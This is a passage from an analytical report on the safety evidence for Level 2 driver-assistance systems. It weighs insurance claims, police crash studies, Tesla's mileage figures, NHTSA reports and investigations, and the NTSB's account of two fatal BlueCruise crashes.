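Drivers can also learn to avoid alerts from a camera. Pnina Gershon, who worked on the Tesla and Volvo studies at MIT, uses the term "check behaviors" for glances at the road just long enough to prevent an alert. She describes them in the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' release *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026), which does not include data on how common they are. Gershon also points out that central screens now combine navigation, music and driving information,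 so it is hard to tell from the direction of a glance whether the driver is checking the route or choosing a song.

Drivers may watch the road constantly and still miss what is on it. In one experiment, drivers encountered a car with a giant pink teddy bear strapped to it. Among those new to Level 2 systems, drivers using one were less aware of the bear than those driving without it. Drivers already familiar with such systems were more aware of the bear with the system on, so experience can improve awareness as well as make drivers complacent. Drivers who were more aware of the bear also tended to spread their gaze more widely across the road. A camera that checks only whether the eyes point forward would not distinguish a driver scanning the traffic from one staring blankly at the car ahead.

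## Crash and insurance records of cars with and without the systems

Unlike recordings of drivers, crash records can in principle show whether smoother driving makes up for lost attention, because crash counts reflect the system's mistakes, the driver's lapses and the effect of automatic emergency braking on both. Researchers usually take one car model, ask the manufacturer which cars were built with the system, and compare how often cars with and without it crash.

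### Insurance claims for BMW, Nissan and Tesla cars

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the claims research body linked to IIHS, gets its records from insurers that cover about 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. The most relevant records here are property damage claims, which cover damage the insured driver does to someone else's vehicle, as in a rear-end crash, and collision claims, which cover damage to the driver's own car in any type of crash.

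HLDI's *2013–17 BMW collision avoidance features* (2021) covers about 8 million insured vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one car insured for one year. HLDI adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the car's model and year, where the owner kept it, and several other factors. The table compares cars that had each package with cars that had none of these features.

| BMW package | Property damage claims | Collision claims | Claims for injuries to others |
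|---|---|---|---|
| AEB with forward collision and lane departure warnings | −13% | −7% | −19% |
| The same plus adaptive cruise control | −25% | −7% (not significant) | −26% (not significant) |
| The same plus lane centering and front cross-traffic alert | −25% | −9% | −31% |

Adaptive cruise control appears to double the reduction in property damage claims, but better automatic emergency braking (AEB) could explain all of the extra reduction. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that BMW fitted better AEB to the cars with adaptive cruise control. On some models, AEB worked at all speeds in cars with adaptive cruise control but only up to 35 mph in cars without it. Lane centering appears to add no further reduction.

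The result for lane centering is also less certain than it looks from the two identical figures. Cars with adaptive cruise control but no lane centering made up less than 1% of the insured vehicle years. Given HLDI's margins of error, lane centering could have raised or lowered property damage claims by roughly 15%.

HLDI's results for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist changed as more data came in. *Impact of Nissan ProPILOT Assist on insurance losses* (HLDI, 2019) reported that 2018 Rogues with the system had 12% fewer property damage claims and 28% to 43% fewer injury claims, depending on the type. Only one of these reductions was statistically significant, and Rogues with ProPILOT made up only 2% of the data, or about 9,000 vehicle years. The paper concluded that early evidence showed the system "is preventing crashes", but it called for more research. By 2021, HLDI had added the 2019 model and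 more claims. According to IIHS, HLDI then found 8% fewer property damage claims for Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB, and no further reduction for adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT.

In a 2017 study of the Tesla Model S, HLDI found 13% fewer collision claims after software updates introduced Autopilot. The updates also added automated lane changes and side-collision avoidance, and HLDI could not tell which software each car was running, so the study does not show how much of the drop was due to Autopilot.

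Claims records measure the effect of these systems poorly because they don't show the type of crash or the road. A scrape in a car park counts the same as a motorway crash. Even automatic emergency braking (AEB), which roughly halves rear-end crashes, reduced property damage claims for the Nissan Rogue by only 8%. The effect of a system that drivers use on only some motorway miles would be even harder to detect in these records.

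### Police-reported crashes and the slow-road check

Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, looked for an effect that the claims records might have hidden. She studied the same cars, 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, but used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 so that she could count only the crashes that Level 2 assistance might prevent. These were rear-end crashes, in which the studied car hit the one ahead, and lane-departure crashes, in which it ran off the road or sideswiped a vehicle going the same way without deliberately changing lanes. Her main analysis covered interstates, freeways and other limited-access roads.

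To estimate mileage, HLDI took pairs of odometer readings from inspections, repairs and sales, worked out the average miles per day and multiplied by the number of days the cars were insured. Cicchino then used negative binomial regression, a standard method for analysing counts of rare events that vary more than pure chance would make them. In effect, the model multiplies miles by a basic crash rate and by a factor for each recorded characteristic:

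$$\text{expected crashes} = \text{miles} \times r_0 \times f_{\text{state}} \times f_{\text{model year}} \times f_{\text{driver}} \times f_{\text{equipment}}$$

Nissan Rogue drivers under 25, for example, hit the car ahead about 2.5 times as often per mile as those aged 25 to 64. The model therefore predicts more crashes for a group of cars with many young drivers, so those extra crashes aren't attributed to the equipment. After these adjustments, a factor of 0.74 for ProPILOT means that drivers with it had 26% fewer crashes per mile than similar drivers without it. The model can't adjust for factors missing from the records, such as how cautious the owner is.

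The table compares Rogues that had ProPILOT with Rogues that had only the relevant crash avoidance feature. For rear-end crashes, that feature is AEB. For lane departures, it is lane departure prevention, which steers the car back when it starts to leave its lane.

| Type of crash and road | Difference with ProPILOT | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, limited-access roads | −26% | −45% to 0% |
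| Rear-end, speed limit of 35 mph or less | −43% | −59% to −20% |
| Lane departure, limited-access roads | −25% | −44% to 0% |
| Lane departure, speed limit of 35 mph or less | −31% | −49% to −7% |
| Lane departure, limited-access roads in the dark | −43% | −65% to −6% |

Crash rates on slow roads help show whether ProPILOT caused the one-quarter reduction in motorway crashes. Below 37 mph, its lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use adaptive cruise control on local streets. If the system were preventing the crashes, the reduction should be large on motorways and close to zero on slow roads. It was larger on slow roads, so something else about these cars or their owners was probably keeping their crash rates down on both kinds of road.

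If the slow-road figure measures how much safer these cars and owners were to begin with, Rogues with ProPILOT should also have had 43% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways. They had only 26% fewer, which would be about 30% more crashes than expected. But the margin of error on the 30% figure runs from about 17% fewer crashes than expected to twice as many, so it is not evidence that ProPILOT causes crashes.

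Odometers don't record the type of road, so this check could miss part of a real benefit. If ProPILOT buyers did more of their driving on motorways, their crash rate would look too low on slow roads and too high on motorways. To explain the whole 43%, though, the share of their driving on slow roads would have to be little more than half that of other Rogue owners, which is a lot to assume about people who bought the same family car. ProPILOT may still have a modest benefit, but these data don't demonstrate one.

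Headlights explain some of the lane departure results. Rogues of these years came with headlights that IIHS rated poor unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. Before adjustment, the lane departure rate on motorways was 41% lower with ProPILOT in the dark but only 12% lower in daylight. But according to IIHS, headlights rated acceptable reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15% compared with poor ones. Even if every car with ProPILOT had the better headlights and no other Rogue did, headlights would account for roughly a third of the difference in the dark. They should matter even less for rear-end crashes, because drivers can see the taillights of the car ahead. Buyers who pay extra for an optional assistance system may also be more careful drivers, but Cicchino had no way to test this.

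The BMW results were weaker. Cars with the Driving Assistant Plus system had 11% fewer lane departure crashes on motorways than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more. Cicchino left out rear-end crashes because of differences in BMW's automatic emergency braking.

### Super Cruise crashes and hard braking

The data in the HLDI and police-report studies showed which cars had a system, but not whether it was engaged. Researchers could sometimes tell whether General Motors' Super Cruise was engaged, because cars with it send data to the company through its OnStar service.

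Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, matched police crash reports from 12 states to Cadillacs with and without Super Cruise. The team came from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute and General Motors, which paid for the study. All the cars had similar automatic emergency braking and lane keeping features, so the comparison was meant to isolate the effect of Super Cruise. Of the 2,351 crashes the team started with, 276 were relevant and happened on roads where Super Cruise works, and 18 of those involved a car that had it. Eleven of the 18 were of a type the system might affect, and for eight of those, OnStar data could establish whether Super Cruise was on.

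Super Cruise had been on at or around the time of the crash in one of the eight cases. The driver had been alternating between Super Cruise and manual steering for several miles, and the system had stopped steering close to where the car hit the one ahead. The researchers could not determine whether Super Cruise played any part in the crash.

Owners in a related study had Super Cruise on for 18% of their motorway miles. If it had no effect on safety, we would expect one or two of the eight crashes to have happened with it on, and one did. But we can learn very little from eight crashes. If Super Cruise had doubled the crash rate, a sample this small would have shown a statistically significant increase only about one time in five. If it had prevented every crash, none of the eight would have happened with it on, but a system that had no effect would also produce that result about 20% of the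 time.

Leslie and colleagues also compared cars equipped with Super Cruise, whether or not it was on, with cars without it, and again found no significant difference. This comparison is limited by the small numbers and by differences between the models involved. The CT6, a large saloon, was involved in 17 of the 18 crashes with Super Cruise cars, while the Escalade, a very large SUV, was involved in 233 of the 258 in the comparison group. The researchers say their result is not a definitive finding of no effect.

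Because crashes are rare, researchers also study more frequent events that might be related to them. In *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues collected OnStar data from 2,642 Cadillac CT6s for 14 months. They compared driving with Super Cruise on to other CT6 trips over the same stretch of road at about the same time of day. They defined hard braking as slowing at more than 2.6 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. It was 1.7 times as likely with Super Cruise off as with it on.

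Most of this benefit probably comes from adaptive cruise control. In similar CT6s without Super Cruise, adaptive cruise control reduced the odds of hard braking by 40% compared with manual driving. Super Cruise reduced them by 42% compared with a mixture of manual driving and adaptive cruise control. The two comparisons differ, but they provide little evidence that lane centering or the driver-facing camera reduced hard braking further. The camera is much of the reason Consumer Reports scored Super Cruise so highly.

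Less hard braking may not mean fewer crashes. It usually suggests that the car is keeping a sensible distance, but a distracted driver who misses a hazard doesn't brake hard either. Drivers also mostly used Super Cruise in light traffic. The researchers adjusted for this, but they had no video or radar data to show what was around the car. However, when Super Cruise asked the driver to take over somewhere other than at an exit, hard braking in the next five seconds was about twice as likely as expected, even after allowing for the gentle slowing that normally accompanies a handover. LeBlanc and colleagues could not tell whether the driver or the car was braking.

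During the 14 months, no car in either group sent an automatic crash notification from a road where Super Cruise works. This is weak evidence about safety, since the owners drove only 1.7 million miles with the system on.

### Why the evidence for automatic emergency braking is stronger

Cicchino found a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes for Rogues with forward collision warning and AEB. Studies that pool data from several carmakers have found similar reductions of 49% to 50% on all roads. The BMW claims data also show a clear but smaller reduction, as expected, because most claims don't involve hitting the car ahead.

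In May 2026, UMTRI announced the results of its latest study with General Motors, which matched records for about 12 million vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 with more than 700,000 police-reported crashes in 18 states. AEB reduced rear-end injury crashes by 57%, pedestrian braking reduced injury crashes with pedestrians by 35%, and lane keep assist led to 14% fewer injury crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. The published summary lists only crash avoidance features and gives no result for Super Cruise, so it can't support claims about Level 2 assistance.

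The study avoids the need for mileage data by using crashes that the feature can't affect. AEB can stop a car from hitting the one ahead, but it doesn't stop other drivers from hitting the car from behind. The number of times a group of cars is struck from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much those cars are on the road in traffic. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of crashes in which cars with and without AEB hit the car ahead, and $C$ and $D$ the numbers in which they are hit from behind, then

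$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{A/C}{B/D}$$

Suppose cars with AEB hit the car ahead 50 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, while cars without it hit the car ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. The ratio is 0.5, so cars with AEB have half the risk of hitting the car ahead. The slow-road check for ProPILOT similarly compares crashes the technology could affect with crashes it should not. These comparisons support a safety benefit from AEB but not from ProPILOT.

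Another large claims study, HLDI (2025), examined successive packages of equipment on 2015–23 Mazdas. The basic package had AEB and forward collision warning. Later ones added adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning and prevention, automatic high beams, pedestrian detection, a driver attention alert and automatic braking in reverse. According to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026), property damage claims fell by 13% with the basic package and by 39% with the fullest one. Claims for injuries to other people fell by 9% and 21%.

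None of these packages included lane centering, so the study doesn't measure Level 2 assistance. It can't isolate the effect of adaptive cruise control either, because Mazda added it together with other features, and HLDI expected the fuller packages to prevent more crashes at higher speeds. The result still matters for how buyers read the scores, because Mazda finished last in Consumer Reports' 2020 assistance test, with 27 points, while other equipment on its cars was associated with large reductions in claims.

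AEB also has far more opportunities to prevent crashes than Level 2 assistance, because it works on most kinds of road and most drivers leave it on. According to Cicchino, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane departure crashes on interstates. If owners used Level 2 assistance for 18% of interstate miles and it prevented every such crash while it was on, total crashes would fall by about 1%. AEB and lane departure prevention would already have stopped some of those crashes.

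### How many crashes a comparison of two systems would need

These studies compare cars with a system against cars without it, not high-scored systems against low-scored ones, and most of the systems are old. The cars in Cicchino's study had early Nissan and BMW systems that required hands on the wheel, and neither company still sells those versions. None of the studies includes BlueCruise, which has the highest score at Consumer Reports.

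Comparing results across the crash studies neither supports nor contradicts the test scores. In Consumer Reports' 2020 test, Super Cruise scored 69 and ProPILOT 40. The crash studies found 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways for Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT, and no detectable difference for cars with Super Cruise. But the reduction for the Rogue probably isn't due to ProPILOT, and the Super Cruise result is based on a handful of crashes.

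A direct comparison would need a lot of driving. Suppose that one system's crash rate is 20% lower than another's, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If cars with the two systems drive the same number of miles, the number of crashes needed in the group with the higher rate is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (1 + 1/R)}{(\ln R)^2}$$

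Here $R$, the ratio of the two crash rates, is 0.8. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 350 crashes for the worse system and 280 for the better one.

Rogues with ProPILOT had 8.9 rear-end and 8.5 lane departure crashes on motorways for every 100 million miles they drove on all roads, or 17.4 in total. At that rate, cars with each system would have to drive roughly 2 billion miles to have 350 crashes, equivalent to 200,000 cars driving 10,000 miles each. The Rogues with ProPILOT in Cicchino's study drove about 820 million miles. Her margin of error for rear-end crashes implies that she could reliably detect only a difference of about 35% or more.

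Two billion miles would be enough only if the 20% difference applied to all motorway crashes of cars with the systems. If the difference exists only while the systems are on, and drivers have them on for 18% of their motorway miles, the overall difference shrinks to 3.6%. The same formula then requires about 12,000 crashes for the worse system, which means nearly 70 billion miles for each system, or a year of driving by 7 million cars.

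Researchers who knew when each system was on could count only those miles and avoid the dilution. The number of miles they would need depends on the crash rate per motorway mile. Americans drive 26% of their miles on interstates, and if Rogue owners do the same, 17.4 crashes per 100 million total miles is about 67 per 100 million motorway miles. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, because the crash count includes other freeways as well as interstates. At a rate of 67, the comparison would take about 520 million miles with each system switched on. The 2,642 Cadillacs in the first Super Cruise study drove 1.7 million miles with the system on in 14 months, enough to expect about one crash. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues later studied 5,829 newer cars in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, but at the same rate of use these would produce only two or three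 crashes in the same time.

The latest UMTRI study shows that a large carmaker has enough cars on the road for this kind of research, at least if it sells a popular system and shares its records of when drivers use it. Comparing two brands would require these records from both.

More miles would not remove the differences between owners. Rogues with and without ProPILOT are the same model, yet their rear-end crash rates differed by 43% on roads where the system was mostly off. Owners of a Ford with BlueCruise and a Tesla with Autopilot chose different cars at different prices, and may drive quite differently. A hidden difference half as large as the one among Rogue owners could cancel out a 20% advantage for the better system, or make one appear where none exists. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing each car with itself on the same roads, as LeBlanc and colleagues did when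 they studied braking just after Super Cruise disengaged. They would still have to account for drivers switching the system on when the road is quiet.

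## Tesla's mileage figures and the federal crash reports

Two public sources seem to offer the crash rates that these studies lacked, but they give opposite impressions. Tesla publishes how many miles its cars drive per crash with its systems on, and these figures make the systems look several times safer than human drivers. NHTSA publishes the crash reports that carmakers must file when a Level 2 system was in use, and these list more than 200 Tesla crashes a month.

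### Which crashes Tesla counts

Tesla's safety reports used to cover mainly Autopilot. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. In November 2025, Tesla switched to reporting figures only for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Carrier Management reported. Consumer Reports has scored only Autopilot, so Tesla's current figures cover a different system from the one in the ranking.

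The latest US figures are below. The first two come from the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), and the other two from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

| Group | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.5 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features such as AEB | 2.2 million |
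| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 |
| US average, all vehicles | 660,000 |

A collision is major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, whoever was at fault. Tesla attributes the crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

Tesla advertises "7x fewer major and minor collisions" with *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* than the US average. This is the least useful of the comparisons, because the two rates are based on different crashes. Tesla takes the US average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and counts every vehicle involved, including many with no airbag deployment. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated Tesla's earlier claim of being ten times safer using only airbag crashes for both rates, the ratio fell to about three. The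 average Tesla is also 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 for the average US vehicle, so many of the other vehicles lack automatic emergency braking.

Splitting the US average crash rate by road type doesn't help, because the federal data have no comparable split. Tesla therefore divided the average using the ratio of highway to non-highway crash rates for its own manually driven cars.

Comparing Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually avoids most of these problems and reduces the advantage from about eight times to two and a half. But drivers use the systems more on highways, where crashes are rarer.

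### Goodall's adjustment for roads and age

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council estimated how much of Autopilot's advantage came from the roads where drivers used it. He used Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, which showed 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than in Teslas driven with only the active safety features.

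Goodall first needed to know where people used Autopilot. An MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of manual miles. He treated these roads as freeways.

Next he needed the difference in crash risk between freeways and other roads, which Tesla did not publish at the time. He took it from a US study that recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars from 2012 to 2014. Weighted by age, their crash rate was 386 per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as high. These rates count only crashes serious enough to report to the police.

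With these numbers he could split Tesla's overall rate by road. In the first quarter of 2021, Teslas had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot on. If $f$ is the rate on freeways, then

$$0.93f + 0.07 \times 2.01f = 23.9$$

This gives about 22.3 crashes on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. Goodall then worked out what the overall rate would have been if Autopilot drivers had done 28% of their miles on freeways, like the drivers in the larger study:

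$$0.28 \times 22.3 + 0.72 \times 44.9 \approx 38.6$$

The same steps raise the manual rate only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had nearly that mix of roads.

His last adjustment was for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers, and drivers that young crash about twice as often as average. Adjusting Tesla's figures to match the national mix of ages raises its crash rates by about 11%.

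| Crashes per 100 million miles, first quarter of 2021 | Autopilot | Manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | −51% |
| Same mix of roads | 38.6 | 49.5 | −22% |
| Same roads and national mix of ages | about 43 | about 55 | −22% |

The age adjustment doesn't change the difference between driving with and without Autopilot, because Goodall had to assume that owners were the same age in both cases. It affects only comparisons with other brands or the US average.

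That quarter was one of Autopilot's better ones. Over all 11 quarters, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10% after the adjustment for roads. By quarter, it ranged from 32% fewer crashes in early 2020 to 9% more in late 2019. The 10% figure assumes that other roads are 2.01 times as dangerous as freeways for the crashes Tesla counts. If they were more than about 2.3 times as dangerous, the advantage would disappear.

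### What Tesla's newer data answer

Tesla has since published crash and mileage figures by type of road in *Article 39*, a set of evidence supporting its application for European approval. The data cover North America from January to October 2025, and Tesla checked them with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The FSD figures are only for cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer.

| Road | Major collisions with FSD | Per million miles, FSD | Per million miles, manual | Difference |
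|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 382 | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |
| All roads, with FSD given the manual mix | – | 0.262 | 0.507 | −48% |

The last row repeats Goodall's adjustment for road type, using Tesla's own crash rates. FSD keeps most of its advantage after the adjustment, whereas Autopilot lost most of its advantage in Goodall's analysis. Tesla has therefore largely answered the objection that FSD's advantage comes from the type of road it is used on, though roads within each class still vary.

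The new data make the old claim for Autopilot look weaker. Among manually driven Teslas, major collisions were about 3.5 times as common per mile off the highway as on it, or 3.2 times if arterial roads count as freeways. If either ratio had applied in 2018–21, Autopilot would have had roughly a quarter to a third more crashes than manual driving after the adjustment. This is a good reason not to rely on the remaining 10% advantage, but it isn't evidence that Autopilot was dangerous, because Tesla's road classes don't exactly match Goodall's.

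The 48% gap for FSD may not be due to FSD either. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving complexity. Drivers can switch FSD off when a situation looks difficult, and the difficult miles then count as manual. The manual group drove 25 billion miles in ten months, about as much as Tesla's whole US fleet drives manually in that time, so it must include many more older cars than the FSD group. People who pay for FSD may also drive differently from those who don't. Nissan Rogues with and without ProPILOT differed by 43% in rear-end crashes on roads where the system was mostly off, so a similar gap can arise without the system causing it.

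The five-second rule probably explains less. NHTSA uses 30 seconds, while Tesla counts a crash ten seconds after the driver takes over as a manual-driving crash. But to cancel the 48%, Tesla would need to have misclassified roughly 350 FSD crashes, nearly as many as it counted.

Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, raised many of these objections to Tesla's November 2025 report. His *New Tesla FSD safety data* concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. He also pointed out that a crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so Tesla may miss some of the worst crashes. This is a serious problem for comparisons with the US average, but it matters less for comparisons between Teslas, because crashes in manually driven Teslas can go missing in the same way.

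The more detailed data deserve somewhat more weight than the report Koopman reviewed. They make it unlikely that supervised FSD is several times as dangerous as driving the same cars manually, but they can't show whether it is safer.

Tesla's European figures are less settled. In July 2026, after 65 million km, Tesla claimed that FSD was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving, but the ratio had fallen to 4.1 by 102 million km, according to EVwire.

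These figures and reports don't show how Tesla compares with other brands. Koopman notes that General Motors claims no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise. That is more than the roughly 520 million miles that a comparison of two systems might need, but the claim isn't directly comparable with Tesla's figures, which include crashes regardless of fault. A crash caused by another driver would be left out of General Motors' figure but included in Tesla's if an airbag deployed.

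### What carmakers must report to NHTSA

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Companies that develop or operate automated vehicles such as robotaxis must also report crashes, under separate criteria.

At first, companies had to report a Level 2 crash if someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and towing alone no longer made a crash reportable. A brand's count could therefore have fallen in the second half of 2025 even if its cars crashed as often as before.

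Tesla's count of crash reports rose in 2026 despite the narrower rule, from 135 for March to 209 for June and a record 236 for July (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Four of the July crashes were fatal, and Tesla's data confirmed that Autopilot or FSD had been engaged in all four. In one, a Model 3 turning left in Maryland failed to yield to a motorcycle, and three people died. Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version and whether the system was approved for that road. "Engaged" can also mean that the system was on up to 30 seconds before the crash, so the published reports don't establish whether the driver or the car made a mistake.

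The federal crash reports don't include the number of miles driven or the number of cars with the system. In a letter to NHTSA, Senators Markey and Blumenthal say the agency describes the order requiring these reports as an early warning of defects (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The senators want the order to also require mileage, fleet size and road type.

Carmakers can only report crashes they know about, and they also differ in how they find out. Teslas send crash data automatically when they have a mobile connection and the equipment survives. A company without such a system may depend on complaints, police inquiries or lawsuits, and a customer who complains may not mention that lane centering was on.

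Suppose two brands have the same true rate of one reportable crash per 5 million miles with the system on. Brand A's customers drive 1 billion such miles a month, and brand B's drive 100 million. Brand A learns of 95% of its crashes because its cars report them automatically, while brand B learns of 20%.

| | Brand A | Brand B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 1 billion | 100 million |
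| Actual crashes | 200 | 20 |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 4 |
| Reported crashes per 100 million miles | 19 | 4 |

Brand A reports nearly 48 times as many crashes as brand B, although the systems are equally safe. Dividing by miles corrects for fleet size, but brand A's reported crash rate is still almost five times brand B's. If brand B's system crashed four times as often as brand A's, its reported rate would still be lower, at 16 per 100 million miles.

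Trends within one brand are also hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that Tesla filed 950 reports of driver assistance crashes with airbag deployments for January to September 2026. Reports rose by 186% off the highway and 160% on it compared with a year earlier, and Motorhead argues that crashes are growing faster than miles. But the non-highway share of FSD miles in Tesla's safety reports also rose, from 36% to 42%. That change alone would raise the overall FSD crash rate by about 7%, even if the rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level. The federal counts also combine Autopilot and FSD, so dividing them by FSD miles would overstate FSD's crash rate.

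Outsiders cannot reconcile the federal count with Tesla's own figures. Drive Tesla Canada reported more than 20 million FSD miles a day in early 2026. At one major collision per 5.5 million miles, that would produce about 110 collisions a month, roughly half of the 236 reports for July. The difference could come from Autopilot crashes, the 30-second window, injuries without airbag deployments or growth in mileage since the winter, but the public data do not show how much each contributes.

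Researchers can compare crash rates per mile when a company discloses how far its vehicles have driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers, but still concluded that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, published separate human crash rates for freeways and surface streets to make such comparisons fairer. Ranking Level 2 systems this way would require comparable records from several carmakers.

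### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

The crash reports are more useful for finding particular faults. NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and expanded it in June 2022, according to Fortune (2023). The investigation led to the December 2023 recall of 2 million cars, in which Tesla used a software update to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and other checks on drivers.

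NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024. Its closing report covers 956 crashes. The agency set aside about half of them, for example because another car was at fault or there was too little information, and grouped the remaining 467:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.
- In 145, the Tesla left the road in slippery conditions, such as on a wet surface.
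- In 111, the Tesla left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the steering.

NHTSA found that foreseeable misuse of Autopilot by drivers apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It called Tesla an industry outlier because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on where it would work. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to adjust the steering and then switching off, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving.

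Consumer Reports had marked down largely the same weaknesses in 2020: the reliance on steering force to monitor drivers, the effort needed to override the steering, and the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads. NHTSA later reached the same conclusions from crash records, which is some of the best support for including these criteria in a test.

The tests match the other two groups of crashes less closely. Consumer Reports praised Autopilot for being clearly on or off and for sounding a warning whenever it switched off, but these signals evidently did not stop drivers from switching off the steering by accident in 111 crashes. None of the 36 tests dealt specifically with slippery roads, which accounted for another 145 crashes.

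NHTSA's findings also don't show that systems with better scores crash less. The agency investigated Autopilot because of its crashes and did not calculate comparable crash rates for other brands. Several rivals also relied on steering wheel sensors in 2020 and could be used on unsuitable roads, but they had far fewer reported crashes to prompt an investigation, perhaps because they were driven fewer miles or their crashes were reported less reliably. In 2024, NHTSA also opened an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which had scored highly.

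### The open investigations of Full Self-Driving

When NHTSA closed the Autopilot investigation, it opened another into whether the recall update was sufficient, partly because updated cars had continued to crash. According to Carrier Management, that investigation was still open in May 2026 and was one of four active investigations of Autopilot and FSD.

Another investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, and it covered 2.4 million cars. By May 2026 it involved at least nine incidents, one fatal, in which FSD had failed in conditions such as fog or sun glare. A third investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and dozens of cases in which FSD drove through red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a final outcome for any of these inquiries. It had already raised similar concerns in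 February 2023, when Tesla recalled more than 360,000 cars with FSD because of how the software behaved at intersections and responded to speed limits.

Consumer Reports tested only Autopilot's speed control and lane centering in 2020, and it left traffic lights out of its later test too. Running a red light is a failure of driving ability, the part of the 2020 test in which Tesla did best. The scores did not predict these faults, but the tests were not designed to measure them.

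## Two fatal crashes with the top-rated system

BlueCruise, which leads Consumer Reports' ranking with 84 points, was on during two fatal crashes in 2024. Two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February and the other in Philadelphia on 3 March. Three people in or beside the stationary vehicles died. Both Ford drivers were wearing seat belts and had minor injuries. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the crashes, largely from data the Fords recorded.

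### San Antonio

At 9:48 pm, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions to a charging station. The speed limit was 70 mph, and his car was holding about 75. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane, probably with some of its rear lights on. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, but the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped.

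| Seconds before impact | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|
| 29 | A chime and a message, because the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 8 | A second chime and message, for the same reason |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Driver looks at the central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Driver looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |
| 0 | Impact at 74.7 mph, with no braking or evasive steering by driver or car |

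In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for one second in total. But the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no further alert. Counting the long glances that triggered the two alerts, he looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds.

AEB was on but did not activate. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether the car detected the Honda.

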